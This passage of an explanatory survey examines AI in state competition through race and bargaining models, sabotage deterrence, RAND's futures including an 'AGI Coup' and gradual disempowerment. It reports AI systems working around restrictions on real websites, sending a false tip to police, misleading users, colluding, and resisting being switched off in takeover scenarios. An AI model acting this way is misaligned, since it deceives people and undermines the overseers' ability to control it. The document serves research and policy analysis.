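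Dafoe restated the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A group can at first choose whether to use a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that rival. Governments usually act before they are beaten, because they can imagine defeat. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel rather than building plane after plane and watching them crash.

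Dafoe's main case is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers brought gunsmiths under central control and, by his account, paid them not to make firearms until the country had lost the skill. Many historians think Japan restricted guns but never forgot how to make them. The policy suited a society that put the samurai at the top, and it lasted about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within about 15 years a revolution brought in a government determined to modernise.

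Britain had a milder experience with electricity. It kept small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until the demands of war made their cost excessive. (Dafoe dates this to the Second World War in the interview, but Parliament approved a national grid in 1926, so the First World War fits better.)

Both cases show that a country can face competition and still be free to choose for a long time. The sea protected Japan, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully and suffered no disaster. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still drives domestic reform. Governments that say they have no choice about AI may therefore have more time than they think.

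Better monitoring would not solve this problem, because a government could know exactly how unreliable its AI was and still deploy it because its rival was doing so. In Feaver's theory, the agent is punished for misbehaving, whereas here competition penalizes a government for declining to use AI. Competition may also lead rivals to adopt similar systems, which could share the same flaw.

Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, has applied his theory to AI himself. He compares AI safety research to inventing the seat belt before the car, but warns that it is hard to predict which technologies will prove safer. His theory explains why a state might hand power to a system it does not trust, and researchers use formal race models to estimate how much risk such a state would accept. The theory doesn't assume anything about what AI systems want, and by itself it doesn't predict that they will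 disobey.

### Bargaining with AI as an opponent

Agency theory assumes that the principal is still in charge. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) examines what happens if it is not. It applies Fearon's bargaining theory, developed for states, to a conflict between people and AI systems. His argument concerns systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate an opponent's moves and have roughly human-level power. They would not need a state of their own, since they could, for example, pool money through cryptocurrencies or fight a civil war inside a weak country.

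Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, war would destroy 20, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 from fighting (0.5 × 80), so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. But if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks AI makes such disagreements, and two other causes of war, more likely:

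| Cause | Why AI may make it worse | Goldstein's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about who would win | No past wars to learn from; test scores reveal little about fighting ability; people may refuse to believe that AI could win | Better measurement, war games, AI that analyses information as people do |
| Shifts in power | AI may improve quickly and in sudden jumps | Limits on AI's growth and its ability to improve itself |
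| No shared limits on fighting | AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in return | Territory for AI systems; separate civilian and military AI |

An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because an AI system that accepts one loses the power to enforce the rest of the agreement, and so do people who give it up. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, also lists power shifts among the reasons people and AI agents might fight instead of negotiating.

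Goldstein uses a game to show why limits on fighting need mutual confidence. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States can build that confidence through familiar rules, such as sparing each other's cities, but people and AI systems would have no history of following such rules with each other.

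The theory covers only a middle range of AI capability. Goldstein excludes systems far stronger than people because they would not bargain with us, just as people do not bargain with ants. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* goes further and compares an AI disaster to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. The theory also treats people and AI as two sides, whereas rival states would probably have rival AI systems. A government might then have to bargain with a foreign power and with its own AI at the same time, which Goldstein does not model.

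Some of his remedies also conflict. He suggests using many different AI designs, because systems that think differently would find it harder to combine against people. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. But an owner of ten very different systems would have to measure ten sets of abilities and aims instead of one, which makes it easier to misjudge who would win.

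## Models of state competition that include loss of control

A state can hardly have too much AI if the AI always obeys it. If control can fail, each extra use of AI increases the state's possible losses as well as its gains, so the state that gains most may be one that uses AI moderately or controls its systems better. Rivalry makes it harder to decide how much AI to use, because a cautious state may fall behind a reckless one and still suffer from the reckless one's mistakes.

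### How much AI a state should adopt

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state chooses a level of AI adoption, a, from 0 (no AI) to 1 (AI wherever it might help), and gains 10a from it. The chance of losing control is h × a, where h is the chance at full adoption, because AI in more places has more opportunities to go wrong. The damage is 100 × a, because a state that relies on AI for more of its work has more to lose. The expected loss is the product of the two, 100ha².

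| Adoption | Net gain if h = 0.02 | Net gain if h = 0.1 | Net gain if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 1.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −10 |

Full adoption is best when h is 0.02, but when h is 0.1 it nets nothing on average, while half adoption nets 2.5. The state that adopts most therefore does not necessarily gain most. An outside observer could easily miss this, because a state that adopts fully when h is 0.1 would usually appear to have come out ahead. It has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of ending up 90 worse off.

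The problem gets worse if the damage crosses borders. If half of any loss falls on a rival, a state with an h of 0.1 does best by adopting fully, whatever the rival does. But if both states adopt fully, each bears half of its own loss and half of the other's and nets nothing, whereas each would net 2.5 if both stopped at half adoption.

Learning the value of h is also valuable. A state that thinks h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.1 should choose an adoption level of about 0.83, for an expected net gain of about 4.2. If it could learn the true value before choosing, its expected net gain would be 5.25.

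### Evidence on the risk

Nobody has measured h for any state, and the available evidence comes from experiments and incidents on a much smaller scale. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI systems learned goals their designers did not intend, and early work suggesting that language models can collude. In some of the tests that AI developers publish of their own models, a model has misled its users or ignored instructions. Testers often design situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary work.

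Incidents are better evidence of ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune and The Business Times, in July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

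These incidents show that a leading developer's models sometimes do things nobody asked for, and that the developer may take weeks to notice. Working around a restriction is also closer to disobedience than giving a wrong answer. But Anthropic could still cut off its models' internet access, so this was not a full loss of control. A false tip on a public website falls far short of threatening a state, which would require a system to keep pursuing an unwanted goal while people tried to stop it, and to have access to something the state depends on.

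Researchers also cannot reliably calculate h from the reports. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks but not in a billion, and even a precise rate for small failures would not give the rate for large ones. Researchers who model competition therefore usually treat the risk as an unknown and ask how rivals would behave at different levels of it.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

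*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known work of this kind, models several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

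A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose 0.5. Each would have an even chance of winning and, if it won, an even chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff would be 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5.

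The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a μ of 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

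Surprisingly, a disaster is more likely when teams know where they stand. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous, so a levelling effect, which in other theories helps the states that are behind, would make everyone less safe in this model.

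The model is deliberately simple. Its biggest weakness is that each team chooses only once, whereas real rivals can slow down when they see each other slow down. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything. If several countries will soon have similar systems anyway, each gains less from finishing first and has less reason to cut safety to do so.

### Rivals that can watch each other

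In a newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two racing firms can respond to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research. If racing together would raise each firm's profits by 5 per cent a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 3 per cent, two evenly matched firms are better off pacing themselves only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 2 per cent a year. Even then, they may race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low. At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on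 what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that can hide its progress for a year can build a year's lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. The results differ because in a single all-or-nothing race, a team can use information to judge when a gamble is worthwhile, while in a long race, rivals can also use it to detect cheating early enough to respond. AI development currently looks more like the long race, so the case for openness is stronger, though it could weaken near the end.

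Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Other company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the idea. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such restraint can serve the companies' own interests. But the model's players are firms that care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments may care more about a disaster than firms do, but they also fear losing a war.

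In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Racing can still be rational because a rival's success may be worse. For example, a firm that expected to lose 10 if it built AGI and 30 if a rival did would still want to be first.

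*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It suggests that making companies pay for the harm they cause could deter unsafe deployment. This would be hard to apply between states because no court could reliably make the United States or China pay the other. The paper also finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage of the race less stable.

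### RAND's games between states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the players are two countries, each of which chooses a normal or an accelerated pace of development. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives the smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which covers misuse, conflict and loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still being first.

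Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > shared cost

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting what it loses by doing so. This gain is 20 when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff with these invented numbers.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
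| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a shared loss of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, but when both do, each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would get under mutual restraint. With a shared loss of 30, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, because a country that accelerates alone would fall from 60 to 50. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the shared loss anyway and does better by accelerating too.

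The result depends on the assumption that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the harm were 30 when one accelerated and 55 when both did, joining the race would leave a country with 5 instead of 10, and restraint would be best whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the countries' strategies.

The other simplification, that the first country to build AGI receives A even if it can't control it, matters more for loss of control. Armstrong and colleagues instead give the winner nothing after a disaster. Suppose a rushed AGI had a 50% chance of escaping its builder's control, which would make it worthless to the builder. The expected prize for an accelerating country would fall from 100 to 50. Even with no shared cost, a country would get 42.5 by accelerating alone, compared with 60 if neither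 accelerated. If its rival accelerated, it would get 35 by accelerating too and 40 by holding back. A state that took loss of control seriously would then have no reason to accelerate, provided that its slower AGI was safe.

In a longer version of the game, AGI might arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country will keep to the normal pace if this earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the normal pace must earn at least 10 more. Each country can also threaten to race for ever if the other cheats, but this works only if they can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

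*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China and finds that, in equilibrium, each sabotages the other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. The two countries might cooperate to limit the technology's spread only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong aims.

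Some critics reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, because the benefits may be smaller than people think and racing makes the rival more likely to race. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, in which hunters do best together but each will hunt alone if he doubts the others. The stag hunt is essentially RAND's game with the higher cost.

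These disagreements are mostly about how large the risks and rewards are, and rival governments may disagree about this too. If one government thinks the shared cost is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will race. The second will see this and race as well, although it fears the result.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, connects rivalry to loss of control more directly. A state that races to build superintelligence could succeed and dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either possibility gives other states a reason to stop it. In power transition theory, the motive for preventive action comes only from the danger of domination. The risk of losing control gives a state a reason to act even if it trusts its rival's intentions.

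Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in a position they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction, under which rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also advise states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

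In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr objects that the threat of sabotage is not credible. One reason to agree is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the very disaster the attacker wants to avoid. Another is that AI improves in many small steps, so a government may not know when its rival has reached the point that would trigger sabotage. Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience.

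An essay from the Lowy Institute objects to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides can still retaliate after an attack, but if the first state to build AGI gains an overwhelming advantage, its rival may be unable to retaliate. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unsafe system before the other did. This objection is strongest if the first AGI gives its builder a decisive advantage. The short leads of today's AI companies are some reason to doubt that it would.

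MAIM could also increase the risk of losing control. A government that expects sabotage will want to hide its projects and finish them quickly, which leaves less time for testing. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy suggests that hidden projects would also make mutual restraint harder to sustain. MAIM therefore explains why rivals might interfere with each other's projects more convincingly than it shows how they could stay safe.

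Two other proposals focus more on what happens if deterrence fails. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people need to retain meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that this depends on enough stability between rival powers to build the necessary institutions.

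### RAND's eight futures

In the models discussed so far, AI causes a disaster but makes no choices. A RAND report by Pavel and colleagues allows for AI acting as a party in its own right. It describes eight possible futures, sorted by how many actors lead in developing AGI and who benefits.

| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
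| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that criminals, companies and political radicals can all use it, and governments struggle to respond. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both secretly break it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China threatens or uses force, perhaps over Taiwan, because it fears falling permanently behind.

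"The AGI Coup" is the only future in which AI systems themselves become the leading power. A few companies rush to build AGI, and armed forces come to rely on it for critical work. The systems cooperate with one another to pursue their own goals and become too important for people to switch off. Pavel and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the scenario:

1. Capable AI systems can acquire goals that conflict with people's interests.
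2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to prevent the systems from acting on those goals.
3. The systems can work together effectively.
4. Together they can overthrow governments.

There is some evidence for the first three, though on a much smaller scale. For example, people tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they have to decide quickly. The fourth is the most speculative, and Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how a coup would happen. If each assumption had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. This figure excludes part of the total risk, because people might also hand over authority voluntarily to make government and business more efficient.

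Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, most of them in AI, and chose futures for their potential impact rather than their likelihood, so their report is little help in judging how worried a government should be. It is more useful for exposing assumptions. In "Authoritarian Advantage", for instance, AGI solves a dictator's problem of dishonest advisers because it is "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", an assumption that "The AGI Coup" drops.

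### States that no longer need their people

People might also lose power without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, consumers choose what to buy, and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose influence even if they keep the right to vote.

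Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy, where people do much of the producing and most of the buying. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If AI tripled GDP from 100 to 300 while labour's share fell to 20 per cent, workers would still earn 60 in total. They would be no poorer, but their pay would be a much smaller part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

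A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which rely largely on income from resources such as oil. Companies that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making citizens' loss of influence harder to reverse. Competition adds to the pressure on firms and states to replace people with AI, much as it does in Dafoe's theory.

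On this argument, most citizens could lose power to the companies and officials who held AI systems even if the tool assumption held and every system did exactly what its holder wanted. GDP, military strength and Beckley's measure of power could all rise at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each system obey its designer would not be enough, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the wider problem.

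*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The objection matters because people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stalled while factories, hospitals and armies still needed them. But AI has improved very quickly so far, and these accounts only require it to do enough jobs to weaken people's influence.

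The comparison with oil states also has a counterexample in Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. A democracy could likewise tax AI profits and share them out before its citizens lost the power to insist on it. The Census Bureau's surveys give little sign yet that AI has displaced workers on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. If they are right, labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages should both begin to fall as AI use deepens, and researchers can check both long before any government stops needing its people.
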